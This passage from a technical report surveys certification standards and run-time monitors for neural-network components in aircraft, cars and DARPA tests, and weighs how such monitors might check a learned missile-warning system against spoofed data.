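The binding text of the ASTM standard never mentions spoofing or attack, and "security" appears only in its list of keywords. The appendices add no requirements, because ASTM labels them nonmandatory. One covers ground collision avoidance, as on the F-16, and another covers timing. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the other three, which cover an adaptive autopilot with the pilot as a second fallback, a neural-network flight controller with a human safety pilot, and a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted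 area. In their account, these three guard against a misbehaving component, and none involves an adversary.

F3269 deals with faults and corruption. A designer could add authentication or include attacks in the safety assessment, but the standard requires neither. The word "assured" can mislead because it describes the evidence behind the data, and falsified data that pass the prescribed checks would still go to the fallback as assured.

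### The military airworthiness handbook

F3269 is a civil standard. The US military judges whether its aircraft are fit to fly by the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook that was not written with run-time assurance of neural networks in mind. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a neural network controller could meet those criteria behind a barrier-function filter, which makes the smallest safe correction to each command.

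The handbook assumes an argument of this form, where C stands for verified properties of the controller, V for those of the vehicle and S for safety:

C and V, therefore S

Nobody can fully verify C for a complex neural network. With a filter, the argument becomes:

C′ and R and V′, therefore S

Here R stands for verified properties of the filter, and C′ and V′ are simpler sets of properties than C and V. Rowanhill and colleagues reviewed sections 14 and 15 of the handbook, which cover system safety and software, and found two criteria that the usual methods could not easily satisfy. One requires engineers to evaluate the software for its contribution to hazards. The filter only partly met this criterion because it prevents only the hazards its safety constraints describe. The other requires a plan to verify every function, and they found no limitation there.

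The new argument still takes a lot of work. The stated total is 51 pieces of evidence, although the breakdown by type adds up to 55, and the largest group is proofs and other mathematics. To show that the barrier functions are correct, engineers need official sign-off on each safety constraint, limits on disturbances from the environment, a reviewed derivation and tests of unusual cases. The first requirement would be difficult for a warning system, because engineers would have to express "no false warning" as a constraint on quantities that the system can measure.

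The study covers an abstract design, and no authority certified an aircraft based on it. Rowanhill and colleagues also did not have time to analyze other important parts of the handbook, including the sections on systems and control behavior. Their result makes it plausible that a filtered neural network could pass a military review, at least where engineers can express the hazard as a limit on motion.

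### Guidance for learned components in late 2026

Regulators are also working on a more direct approach, in which the developer supplies evidence about the learned component itself. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the European and American efforts, apparently as of 2025, from the viewpoint of three manufacturers.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which gives general guidance, in March 2024, according to Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. In November 2025, EASA was consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the specifications to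 particular areas of aviation. No final rule appears to be in force yet.

At first, EASA will accept only components trained offline on labeled examples, and none at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that a learned component doesn't get a lower assigned level merely for being part of a larger system. F3269 makes it possible for a learned component to have a low level because a monitor and a fallback at level A surround it, but it is unclear how EASA would treat such a component. EASA was still exploring run-time monitors, among other methods.

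The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications and settles new questions case by case. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out its principles. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company chose it because the stakes were low (level D) and the pilot makes the decision. The FAA agreed on what evidence it would accept but did not relax its requirements.

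Both regulators take part in work on a joint standard by two industry standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 and ED-324. It covers how developers should manage data and how they should train and verify a model. The draft went out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In late October 2026 the working group's page still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December (EUROCAE, *WG-114*).

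The first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, which apply to the most critical systems. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and puts too little emphasis on testing the finished product.

In *GURU*, a paper from a company that builds monitored AI systems, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that guidance in aviation, nuclear power and national security is converging on learned components with independent checks. They acknowledge that the documents do not form a single certification regime. For European aviation, their claim also goes further than that of Bezzecchi and colleagues, who described monitors as one possibility among several.

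These civil rules don't bind the Space Force, but they are a fair guide to what cautious regulators will accept. If nuclear warning were an aviation function, it would presumably belong at level A, where neither EASA's initial policy nor the joint standard's first release would allow a learned component. Guidance on deliberate attack is also unfinished. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on the information security of AI-based aviation systems, and that too was still a draft in late October.

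## What DARPA's Assured Autonomy program built and tested

ASTM's standard lists what a protected learned component needs, but following it does not show that the result works on a real machine. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, scheduled for 2018 to 2022, paid several teams to test this on an aircraft, an Army vehicle and an undersea vehicle. Some of the learned components interpreted images instead of steering, so they were closer to missile warning than the F-16 or pendulum examples.

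### The program's aim and structure

DARPA called its aim "continual assurance". According to *Assured Autonomy*, engineers provide provisional evidence at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then keep monitoring, updating and evaluating that evidence while the system runs. Older assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once it enters service.

Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing by the official who went on to manage the program, divided the work into four technical areas:

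- *Design for assurance* covered tools for verifying and testing systems with learned components.
- *Assurance monitoring and control* covered monitors that enforce safety limits or notice when operating conditions have moved away from the training data.
- *Dynamic assurance* covered assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, in a form that a computer can re-evaluate during operation.
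- *Integration and experimentation* supplied the vehicles and the test problems.

The plan had one 18-month phase and two 15-month phases. Under Neema's illustrative targets, monitoring could add 50 percent to a system's normal use of computing resources in the first phase, but only 10 percent by the third. The number of physical trials needed for assurance, which he put at 10,000 to 100,000, was to fall by a factor of 1,000.

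The first phase had ended by January 2020, when DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* described three demonstrations. HRL Laboratories and the Army used a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its learned component sorted lidar points into ground and obstacles, while a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behavior departed from a mathematical model. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected a structure on the seabed without a map. The third demonstration used a small Boeing aircraft that had to taxi along a runway. DARPA reported that all three went well but published no failure rates, and Neema said that important work remained before real-world use.

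### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, describe a taxiing network that an unnamed industrial partner, probably Boeing, supplied under the program. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. It receives 360-by-200-pixel color images from a camera on the wing that points toward the aircraft's nose. From each image it estimates how far the nose wheel is from the centerline and how far the aircraft's heading differs from the runway's. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. Asaadi and colleagues count a distance of 2 m or more from the centerline as a failure.

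Boeing's network could fail under conditions that a test program might easily miss. Fremont and four co-authors (2020) searched for such conditions automatically in a flight simulator, using VerifAI, a toolkit for testing AI-based systems. They found some that made the aircraft deviate significantly from the centerline.

Collins Aerospace and its partners (Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota) then built a run-time assurance system around Boeing's taxiing software, following the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, sets out its four monitors:

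| Monitor | What it measured | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Distance from the centerline, by adding up velocity readings from satellite navigation | Normally |
| Computer vision | Distance from the centerline, by finding the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS was unavailable or had the larger estimated error |
| Inertial | Distance from the centerline, by adding up measured accelerations | When neither GPS nor computer vision was available |
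| Network confidence | Whether the camera images resembled the network's training data | When deciding whether to recover from a slowdown or halt |

The order reflects how quickly errors build up. A sideways error of 0.05 m/s in the GPS velocity would put the position estimate off by 2 m after 40 seconds. If the inertial unit's acceleration were wrong by 0.01 m/s², the position error would be ½ × 0.01 × t², which reaches 2 m after 20 seconds and 18 m after a minute. The system therefore used the vision monitor to correct the GPS position from time to time, and started the inertial monitor from the best estimate available from GPS or vision.

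A component called the monitor selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A second component, the contingency manager, used that estimate to order the aircraft to travel at normal speed, slow down or halt. It considered both the aircraft's current position and its predicted stopping position.

The slow command was there because stopping on a runway has its own drawbacks. An aircraft moving at 10 m/s with its heading 3 degrees off needs 50 m to stop if it brakes at 1 m/s². It drifts about 2.6 m sideways on the way, which is beyond a 2 m limit. At 5 m/s it needs only 12.5 m and drifts about 0.65 m. Slowing down also gave the network time to improve its estimate and the monitors time to reach higher confidence.

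To test the system, the Collins team deliberately used badly trained networks. The team ran one network, trained only on morning images, at a clock time of 16:00, first without the monitors and then with them. According to Collins, the first run showed the effect of the training defect, and in the second the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The team ran another network, trained only on afternoon images, at 12:00 with the monitors on, and the system slowed or halted the aircraft when the predicted distance from the centerline became too large.

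Cofer's slides do not give distances from the centerline or the number of runs. They support the claim that the mechanism can catch a badly trained network, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it would. The defect was also easier for the monitors to detect because a change in light that confuses the network does not affect GPS.

DARPA reports that in further tests on the live aircraft, the assurance software detected an obstacle during taxiing and routed the aircraft around it. When someone added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the software stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

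### What the proofs covered

The Collins team generated the code for the monitor selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications instead of writing it by hand. It also generated proofs that the code met those specifications. If the specification requires a halt whenever the predicted stop lies off the runway, the proof rules out a programming mistake that would let the aircraft keep going.

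The team also verified the architecture using assume-guarantee contracts. Each component's contract has the form "if my inputs satisfy A, my output will satisfy G". A GPS monitor might guarantee a position within 1 m if the velocity readings are accurate to within a stated limit. The contingency manager might then assume a position within 1 m and guarantee a halt in time. A tool called AGREE checks that every assumption inside the system follows from another component's guarantee. A second tool, Resolute, assembles the results into an assurance case.

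Proofs about the software cannot establish assumptions about the outside world, such as that the GPS signal comes from real satellites or that the painted line is the runway's centerline. Cofer describes the monitors as based on "traditional verified (or verifiable) algorithms", a weaker claim than the one for the selector. He also asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They probably can for taxiing, since distance from a line is a simple quantity.

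Because the monitors are linked, falsified data could spread from one to another. If an adversary painted a false centerline 3 m to the left, the vision monitor could accept it, use it to reset the GPS position, and pass the same error to the inertial monitor as its starting point. The three estimates would then match but be wrong. This could happen only if the selector relied on the vision estimate at some point, but a cleanly painted line would give an edge detector high confidence. Cofer's slides do not include a test of this kind.

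Asaadi and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centerline. Their model divides the runway's width into nine bands, seven of which lie within that limit. It is designed to spread probability evenly across the bands when the data are unlike any used to build it. If "evenly" means equal probability for each band, the model would give a 7/9, or 78 percent, chance of being within the limit even with no useful information about the aircraft's position. A trigger threshold for this probability would therefore have to be well above 78 percent.

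### Vanderbilt's score for unfamiliar inputs

The Vanderbilt University team monitored the neural network's input instead of the aircraft's position. Vanderbilt's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes an **assurance monitor** as an algorithm that calculates how far a network's output can be trusted, based on whether the network's input resembles the training data. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) explain the method in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* and test it in a driving simulator.

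The monitor first scores how strange each image is, and Cai and Koutsoukos built two versions of this step. One uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The score is the difference between the original and the reconstruction, which is small for familiar images. The other trains a network to map familiar images close to a single central point, and the score is the distance from that point.

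A raw score means little by itself, so the monitor compares it with the scores of calibration images, which are familiar images that engineers kept out of the training set. This comparison is called conformal prediction. Its result is a p-value:

p = (number of calibration images at least as strange as the new one) / (number of calibration images)

Cai and Koutsoukos used 2,040 calibration images in their main test. If 20 of them are at least as strange as a new image, the new image's p-value is about 0.01. For familiar images, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a monitor that trips below 0.01 will trip on about 1 percent of them. At 20 images a second, it will give a false alarm about every five seconds.

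The monitor therefore combines several p-values to detect a run of small ones. In a simplified form of the calculation, it multiplies together a factor of 1/(2√p) for each p-value. Ten values of 0.5 give about 0.03, while ten values of 0.01 give nearly 10 million. The autoencoder version then keeps a running total of the logarithm of this product, subtracting a fixed amount with each image so that the effect of brief anomalies fades. One of its settings subtracts 6 per image and has an alarm threshold of 156. If the logarithm stayed at 16, the total would grow by 10 with each image and pass the threshold after 16 images, or 0.8 seconds.

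In the main test, a simulated car approached a stopped car from about 100 m away at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a learned controller applied the brakes. The network had trained on 8,160 images with little or no rain, and its average error on familiar images was 0.56 m. In heavier simulated rain, which affected the images but not tire grip, the error in one run reached almost 11 m and the car crashed.

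Cai and Koutsoukos ran 200 episodes, 108 with familiar conditions and 92 in which the rain went beyond the training range:

| Version | False alarms | Missed episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 to 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 18 to 20 images (0.9 to 1.0 s) |
| Distance from a central point | 0 to 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 12 to 21 images (0.6 to 1.0 s) |

The ranges cover different settings of each version. A car at 100 km/h travels 17 to 29 m during such a delay, so a designer would have to add that distance to the trigger threshold.

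These results are good but small in scale. The one ordinary episode that Cai and Koutsoukos illustrate lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, 108 of them amount to less than 13 minutes of driving, which is too little to judge much about a system that must run all year. The settings also came from a search for short delays, apparently on the same episodes, which would make the figures look somewhat better than they should.

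Computing time is another limit. The distance version took about 2 milliseconds per image, roughly half as long as the network it was checking. The autoencoder version took 19 to 75 milliseconds, depending on how many reconstructions it made. At the top of that range, it could not keep up with images arriving every 50 milliseconds.

The mathematics limits false alarms on familiar data, but not misses. The false-alarm guarantee is weaker in the distance version because successive video images resemble each other, so their p-values are not independent. Both versions are themselves neural networks, so neither is a monitor in the strict sense of a simple, verified part. Perception Simplex, a later design, uses a verified obstacle detector instead.

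The monitor's score measures how unusual the data are, which is a poor guide to whether the data for a rare event are false. In missile warning, a real large-scale attack would be unfamiliar because nobody has ever recorded one, so the monitor might lead operators to distrust the learned component just when it was right. A spoofed attack copied from recorded test flights might look perfectly familiar.

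### How far the tests involved an adversary

The published tests were less ambitious than the goals Neema set out in his 2017 briefing. He promised to guarantee safety properties "in adversarial environments", and his example platform was an unmanned ship that had to learn the tactics of a vessel trying to evade it.

The closest test to deception was a second simulation by Cai and Koutsoukos, which used attacks devised by other researchers. Black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network as it turned a corner. The attack caused a crash in 69 of 105 episodes, and the monitor raised an alarm in all 105. However, Cai and Koutsoukos give no false-alarm count for this test, so the result does not show whether the monitor could tell an attack from an ordinary corner.

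The painted lines were designed to fool only the driving network. Cai and Koutsoukos say that researchers still need to study attacks that deceive both the network and the monitor. A capable adversary would try such attacks, but no published test from the program appears to have involved an opponent who knew about the monitors and adapted to them.

DARPA has addressed deception mainly in other programs. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which it announced in 2019, worked on defenses against inputs crafted to mislead a model. The more recent SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) concerns teams that attack military AI systems to assess them.

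### What followed

In the second phase, Collins and Boeing moved from taxiing to avoiding other aircraft in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a design closer to a classic simplex architecture, because it can fall back on a backup planner and not just brake. A neural network and the conventional backup planner each propose a route around an intruding aircraft. The run-time assurance system predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the intruder will go, then selects a plan. The companies tested the system in flight, and their demonstrations included a deliberately defective network and a moving storm cell.

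Cofer and two colleagues also examined the collision-avoidance network with Marabou, a tool that can prove properties of neural networks. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away, but found that it does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. This failure is a good reason to have a monitor and not to rely on flight tests alone, which might never include that exact geometry.

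By 2023 Cofer had become fairly cautious about certification. He thought regulators could soon accept learned components whose failure would have only minor effects, and perhaps very simple networks even at level A. These networks would take a few sensor readings with known ranges, "not images". He expected complex vision networks to remain a challenge wherever the highest assurance was necessary. A learned detector of missile launches in infrared images would be one of these complex networks.

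Later work has gone beyond the program's taxiing results. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes another run-time monitor for camera-based centerline tracking, which He and Schumann developed at NASA's Ames Research Center and tied to EASA's guidelines for machine learning. Boeing tested automated taxiing at Ames with a Cessna Caravan. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that the tests were part of a project with EASA to establish what regulators should require. The system was still experimental, and Boeing (2025) expected pilots to monitor it constantly, as they do an autopilot. Neither Boeing nor EASA appears to have said that it uses the monitors from DARPA's program.

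DARPA followed Assured Autonomy with ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), which combines learned components with explicit rules and reasoning. Cofer lists autonomous intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance among its intended uses. These are closer to missile warning than aircraft taxiing is.

DARPA made the Assured Autonomy tools available to the public, but no fielded military system is publicly known to rely on them.

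## Verified detectors as monitors of learned perception

Most of the monitors described so far protect moving machines, whereas a missile warning system detects and classifies events. Its monitor therefore has to check whether a detection is correct. The closest tested design, *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), comes from self-driving cars and uses a conventional lidar algorithm to check whether a neural network has missed an obstacle.

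Bansal and colleagues concentrated on missed obstacles because of real crashes. They reviewed four fatal collisions with public investigation reports. In three, the car's software failed to detect an obstacle (one each of a truck, a semi-trailer and a crash barrier's end cushion). In the fourth, it disregarded a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. They caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.

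### Checking only that something is there

The learned component in Perception Simplex is Apollo 5.0, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Depth Clustering, an older algorithm that finds obstacles by geometry, without training, runs alongside it. The monitor compares the two lists of obstacles. If Depth Clustering detects an obstacle that Apollo does not, and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the fallback brakes fully. Otherwise Apollo keeps control.

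Depth Clustering can do this job because avoiding a collision requires much less information than driving. If a pedestrian, a wall and a parked van occupy three patches of road, a route that avoids all three patches is safe, whatever the objects are. Bansal and colleagues therefore drop classification from the monitor's task. The monitor needs only the distance to each obstacle and the line on the road that the car must not cross. Overestimating the distance is the more serious error, because the car may hit the obstacle, whereas underestimating it makes the car brake early.

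### Deriving the detection guarantee

The proof that Depth Clustering will find an obstacle comes from a companion paper by Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. The lidar carries a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a fixed angle, and the whole stack spins. In every direction it produces a column of points, starting with the lowest beam. Depth Clustering calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next. The argument then runs as follows:

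1. Between two points on flat ground the slope is 0°, and between two points on a vertical surface it is 90°. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, here 10°, the algorithm marks an obstacle.
2. Suppose one beam hits the ground in front of an obstacle and the next two hit the obstacle. The slope starts at 0°, takes some value in between on the line from the ground to the obstacle, and ends at 90°. The two changes add up to 90°, so at least one of them is 45° or more, and the algorithm cannot miss it.
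3. An obstacle is therefore certain to trigger the algorithm if it is tall enough to catch two beams. A laser at height H, tilted downward by an angle ξ, has a beam at height H − x·tan ξ when it reaches distance x. The beams fan out, so the gaps between them grow with distance. Two beams that differ by 0.3° are about 0.26 m apart at 50 m and 0.52 m apart at 100 m.
4. The exact minimum height jumps up and down with distance, because different beams strike the foot of the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line that lies on or above all the jumps.

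The result is a simple condition. The algorithm is certain to find an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the threshold. An obstacle below the line may still trigger the algorithm, for example if it catches one beam and the slope from the ground is steep enough, but there is no guarantee.

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on air taxis, uses an even simpler version. It requires each dimension of an obstacle's surface to be at least twice the widest gap between beams. If that gap is 1°, then k is about 0.035 and b is zero, so the algorithm is certain to find an object 1 m across at any distance up to 28.6 m.

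The original proof extends to leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads and range errors within a known limit. It requires that at least one beam reach the ground in front of the obstacle and that the obstacle be wide enough to catch the beams (17 cm at 75 m for one of the lidars). Every beam that strikes a solid surface within range must also produce a reading. Fog can break this last condition, as can an object that an adversary has made extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.

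### From detection range to safe speed

Once a safety policy fixes the smallest obstacle that matters, the condition gives a distance. An obstacle of height H is certain to trigger the algorithm once it is within (H − b)/k. The designer takes the smaller of this distance and the lidar's range in the current weather, and subtracts a safety margin. The car must be able to stop in the distance D that remains. If L is the computing delay and a the deceleration, the highest safe speed v satisfies

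vL + v²/(2a) = D

which gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Bansal and colleagues calculate a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, for a simulated car approaching the back of a sedan, which is 0.75 m high. The car can brake at 7.5 m/s², the assumed delay is 0.01 s and the margin is 0.1 m. At 17.71 m/s, the car covers 0.18 m during the delay and 20.91 m while braking, so with the margin the guaranteed detection range must be about 21.2 m. The lidar reaches 100 m in clear air, so the height condition sets the speed limit here.

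In haze, the lidar's range would determine the safe speed. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range by a factor of 10, and dense fog by a factor of 100. With a range of 10 m and the same margin, the safe speed drops to about 12.1 m/s.

The assumed delay of 0.01 s looks optimistic. In the paper's measurements, obstacle detection took up to 0.038 s and the rest of the monitor's work up to 0.010 s. If both maximums occurred together, the speed limit would be 17.4 m/s. The difference is small, but the proof requires the worst-case delay, and 0.01 s is closer to the average.

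Cautious assumptions can reduce performance much more than this. For the air taxi, Bansal and colleagues first assumed a deceleration of only 1.34 m/s², which allowed for wind, a full load and two failed engines. When they let the controller estimate in flight how hard the vehicle could brake, an unobstructed landing from 100 m took 34 percent less time. However, a sudden loss of braking power briefly leaves the vehicle moving too fast for its guarantee to hold.

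### The simulation and the road data

To test the complete design, Bansal and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle in the path of a simulated car. They varied the starting speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the starting distance from 10 to 100 m, and ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first configuration, Apollo controlled the car alone. In the second, the car braked from the first moment, which gave the best result braking could achieve. In the third, they deleted the obstacle from Apollo's output, and the monitor had to detect the missing obstacle.

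Below 17.71 m/s, the third configuration gave the same outcomes as immediate braking. Under some starting conditions, a collision was unavoidable in both, such as at 15 m/s and a distance of 10 m, where the car needs 15 m to stop. Above 17.71 m/s, the monitored car collided more often than the car that braked immediately. These results match the proof's prediction, although only three of the tested speeds (5, 10 and 15 m/s) were below the limit, and every run used the same kind of obstacle.

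In a broader test on real data, Bansal and colleagues ran Depth Clustering on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from a public collection recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. The scenes contained 7,565 labeled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and flagged 163 as possible misses. After inspecting these by hand, they concluded that none was a real miss, attributing 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place, and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had found but split into two boxes.

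If the 7,565 trials had been independent, zero misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.04 percent with 95 percent confidence. They were not independent, because the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames. The people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the method. The result is still good evidence that the proof describes how the algorithm behaves on ordinary roads in clear weather.

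### Where the guarantee stops

The monitor checks whether an obstacle exists but does not classify it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. If Apollo misses the deer, the monitor triggers the brakes. Once Apollo detects it, the monitor returns control, even if Apollo then drives into the deer. Hitting the deer may be the right choice if the alternative is a worse crash with another vehicle, but the monitor cannot compare the two outcomes.

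The only override in Bansal and colleagues' system is a full stop, which has no equivalent in missile warning. Their proof also assumes that obstacles are stationary, although it still holds for those moving away. They exclude attacks that feed false signals to the lidar.

For missile warning, the most important omission is that the proof covers missed detections but not false ones. Depth Clustering's further steps, which filter out noise and group points into objects, reduce false detections, but the proof does not cover these steps. In a car, a false detection causes some needless braking. Bansal and colleagues found little effect on speed in their simulation, partly because the monitor acts only when it also detects a risk of collision.

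### Letting the two parts exchange information

A car that comes to a full stop whenever its two detectors disagree can be safe but hard to use. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) adds two links between the learned component and the monitor.

The first link sends feedback from the monitor to the learned component. When the monitor rejects a plan, it returns the constraint that the plan violated, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check; otherwise, the fallback brakes. The usual simplex safety argument still applies.

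The second link is more unusual, because it lets the monitor use outputs from the learned component. Safety standards normally forbid this, since an error in the learned component could spread to the monitor that is supposed to catch it. Bansal and colleagues allow it under an independence condition. They draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. The monitor may use function B while checking function M only if no path of arrows leads from B to M or from M to B.

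In their car, M is obstacle detection and B is lane detection. Both use the same sensors, which the condition permits, but neither uses the other's output. With lane detection, the monitor can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only release the throttle for one in a neighboring lane, and ignore the rest. The condition rules out any function that feeds obstacle detection, because a fault in that function could corrupt both the detector and its monitor. Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions that depend on obstacle detection, because a link from such a function would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

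The guarantee is that a fault in obstacle detection alone still cannot cause a collision. If lane detection fails as well, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault makes the car's planning fail, f₂ the same for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault corrupts the monitor. When both functions are faulty, the probability of failure is:

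| Design | Probability of failure | With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5, f₃ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.20 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.36 |
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.60 |

The values in the last column are invented, but the three designs would rank in the same order for any values, apart from ties. Bansal and colleagues regard the extra risk as acceptable because neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. The independence condition doesn't establish how often both fail, because it concerns the layout of the software rather than statistics. Two functions with no path between them can still share an input, and a fault in that input could disable both at once.

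The measured gain comes from a small experiment in a driving simulator, in which an undetected obstacle stood in the neighboring lane, close to the car's lane. With Perception Simplex, the car finished its route in only one of ten runs, because it usually stopped for the obstacle even though its path was clear. Adding the lane link raised this to seven. Without a monitor, the learned driver finished all ten runs, and did so faster. Because no version collided, the experiment shows a difference in convenience but not in safety.

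In a second experiment, the obstacle was in the car's own lane. The unmonitored driver hit it every time. Both monitored versions stopped every time, and neither finished the route.

Bansal and colleagues had to test the feedback link in a different simulator because their learned driver could not accept constraints. In that simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. They compare this result with the failed runs in the first simulator rather than with the same planner without feedback, so it is hard to say how much the link contributed. Nobody has yet tested the two links together in one car.

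### A fixed rule for launches

For launch detection, a fixed rule on brightness, duration and motion could take the place of Depth Clustering. Saltini and colleagues describe a simpler version, which uses preset alert thresholds. A hypothetical rule might report a possible launch if a heat source is at least 10 units brighter than its surroundings in five consecutive images and moves between images as a rising missile could.

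Suppose the error in each brightness measurement never exceeds 3 units. A source with a true brightness of 13 or more will then always measure at least 10, so it is certain to pass the brightness test. A source below 7 is certain to fail it, and in between the outcome depends on the noise. The guarantee therefore holds only above a certain signal strength. If J is the strength of the missile's infrared emission toward the satellite, R the distance, τ the fraction that gets through the atmosphere and c a constant of the sensor, the condition is

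J ≥ 13R²/(cτ)

This would serve the same purpose as y ≥ kx + b does for the car. Distance is the easiest of the three quantities to fix in advance. From geosynchronous orbit, the distance to a point on the visible side of the Earth varies only between about 35,800 and 41,700 km, which changes the required emission by a factor of less than 1.4. J and τ are harder to fix.

Two technical problems would weaken the guarantee even without an adversary. The lidar proof relies on a strict limit on range error, but infrared sensor noise often has no such limit, so the guarantee would hold only with high probability. Also, a missile that climbs almost straight toward the satellite hardly moves in the image. Engineers would have to either exclude such launches from the guarantee or relax the motion test for them, which would admit more harmless heat sources.

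### An obstacle's height and a missile's brightness

The car's guarantee starts from a minimum height, and Bansal and colleagues assume that regulations will supply it. A road authority could require every vehicle and structure to be taller than 10 cm, for instance, and the engineers would then choose a lidar and a speed limit to match. An adversary's missile is under no such authority:

| What the guarantee needs to know | Obstacle on the road | Adversary's missile |
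|---|---|---|
| The weakest case to detect | A regulator can set a minimum height | The adversary chooses the motor, so the minimum brightness is an estimate |
| Conditions between object and sensor | The car can slow down in fog | The adversary can choose when to launch, and the satellite must keep watching through cloud |
| Motion | The proof assumes a stationary obstacle | The adversary chooses the trajectory |
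| Earlier examples | Engineers can measure ordinary vehicles at will | Analysts depend largely on the launches an adversary has carried out |

Physics limits the adversary's choice, because launching an intercontinental missile always releases a large amount of energy. The missile has to accelerate its payload to roughly 7 km/s. For a one-tonne payload, that takes at least ½ × 1,000 × 7,000² joules, or 24.5 billion joules, which averages 136 megawatts over a three-minute burn. A real motor releases far more. The minimum is lower for shorter-range missiles, which need less speed. But the energy requirement does not fix how much infrared light reaches the satellite in the wavelengths it measures, which also depends on the propellant, the altitude and the weather.

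Engineers could take an intelligence estimate of the dimmest credible missile, add a margin and prove that the rule detects anything brighter. The proof would be sound, but the guarantee would be only as reliable as the estimate. A larger margin would lower the detection threshold and so cause more false warnings.

The rule would help with only one kind of disagreement, when it finds a bright, rising source that the learned component missed. That would be a good reason to suspect a missed attack. If the learned component reported a launch and the rule found nothing, the report might be a false warning or the missile might be too dim for the rule. SciTec says that its new processing detects stealthier threats, which are the most likely to fall below the guaranteed strength.

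Missile warning also cannot drop classification the way the car's monitor does. A rocket carrying a satellite could pass the same tests of brightness, duration and motion as one carrying a warhead. The rule could confirm that a rocket had probably launched, but officials also need to know its type and destination.

The links in Synergistic Simplex could make a fixed rule more useful. The monitor could send the learned component the position of a source it had missed and request a second analysis of those images. The rule could also use a learned estimate of cloud cover to calculate how much infrared light was getting through. The independence condition would allow this only if the launch detector did not use the same cloud estimate, though a designer might well want it to. Even a design that met the condition could take all its data from one satellite. Falsified data from that satellite could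 cause errors in the launch detector, the cloud estimate and the fixed rule together. Bansal and colleagues' proof would not apply in that case because it assumes that every sensor works correctly.

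## When a monitor can and cannot tell a spoofed attack from a real one

A monitor can assess whether an attack is real only from the data it receives. The safety proofs for simplex architectures assume that errors in these data stay within a limit, but an adversary has no reason to respect that limit. What a simple monitor can still do depends on where the deception enters the system.

Suppose the hypothetical launch rule described earlier, with its threshold of 10 units of brightness, monitors a learned component, and both receive data from the same satellite.

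| Deception | What reaches the monitor | Does the monitor catch it? | What else would help |
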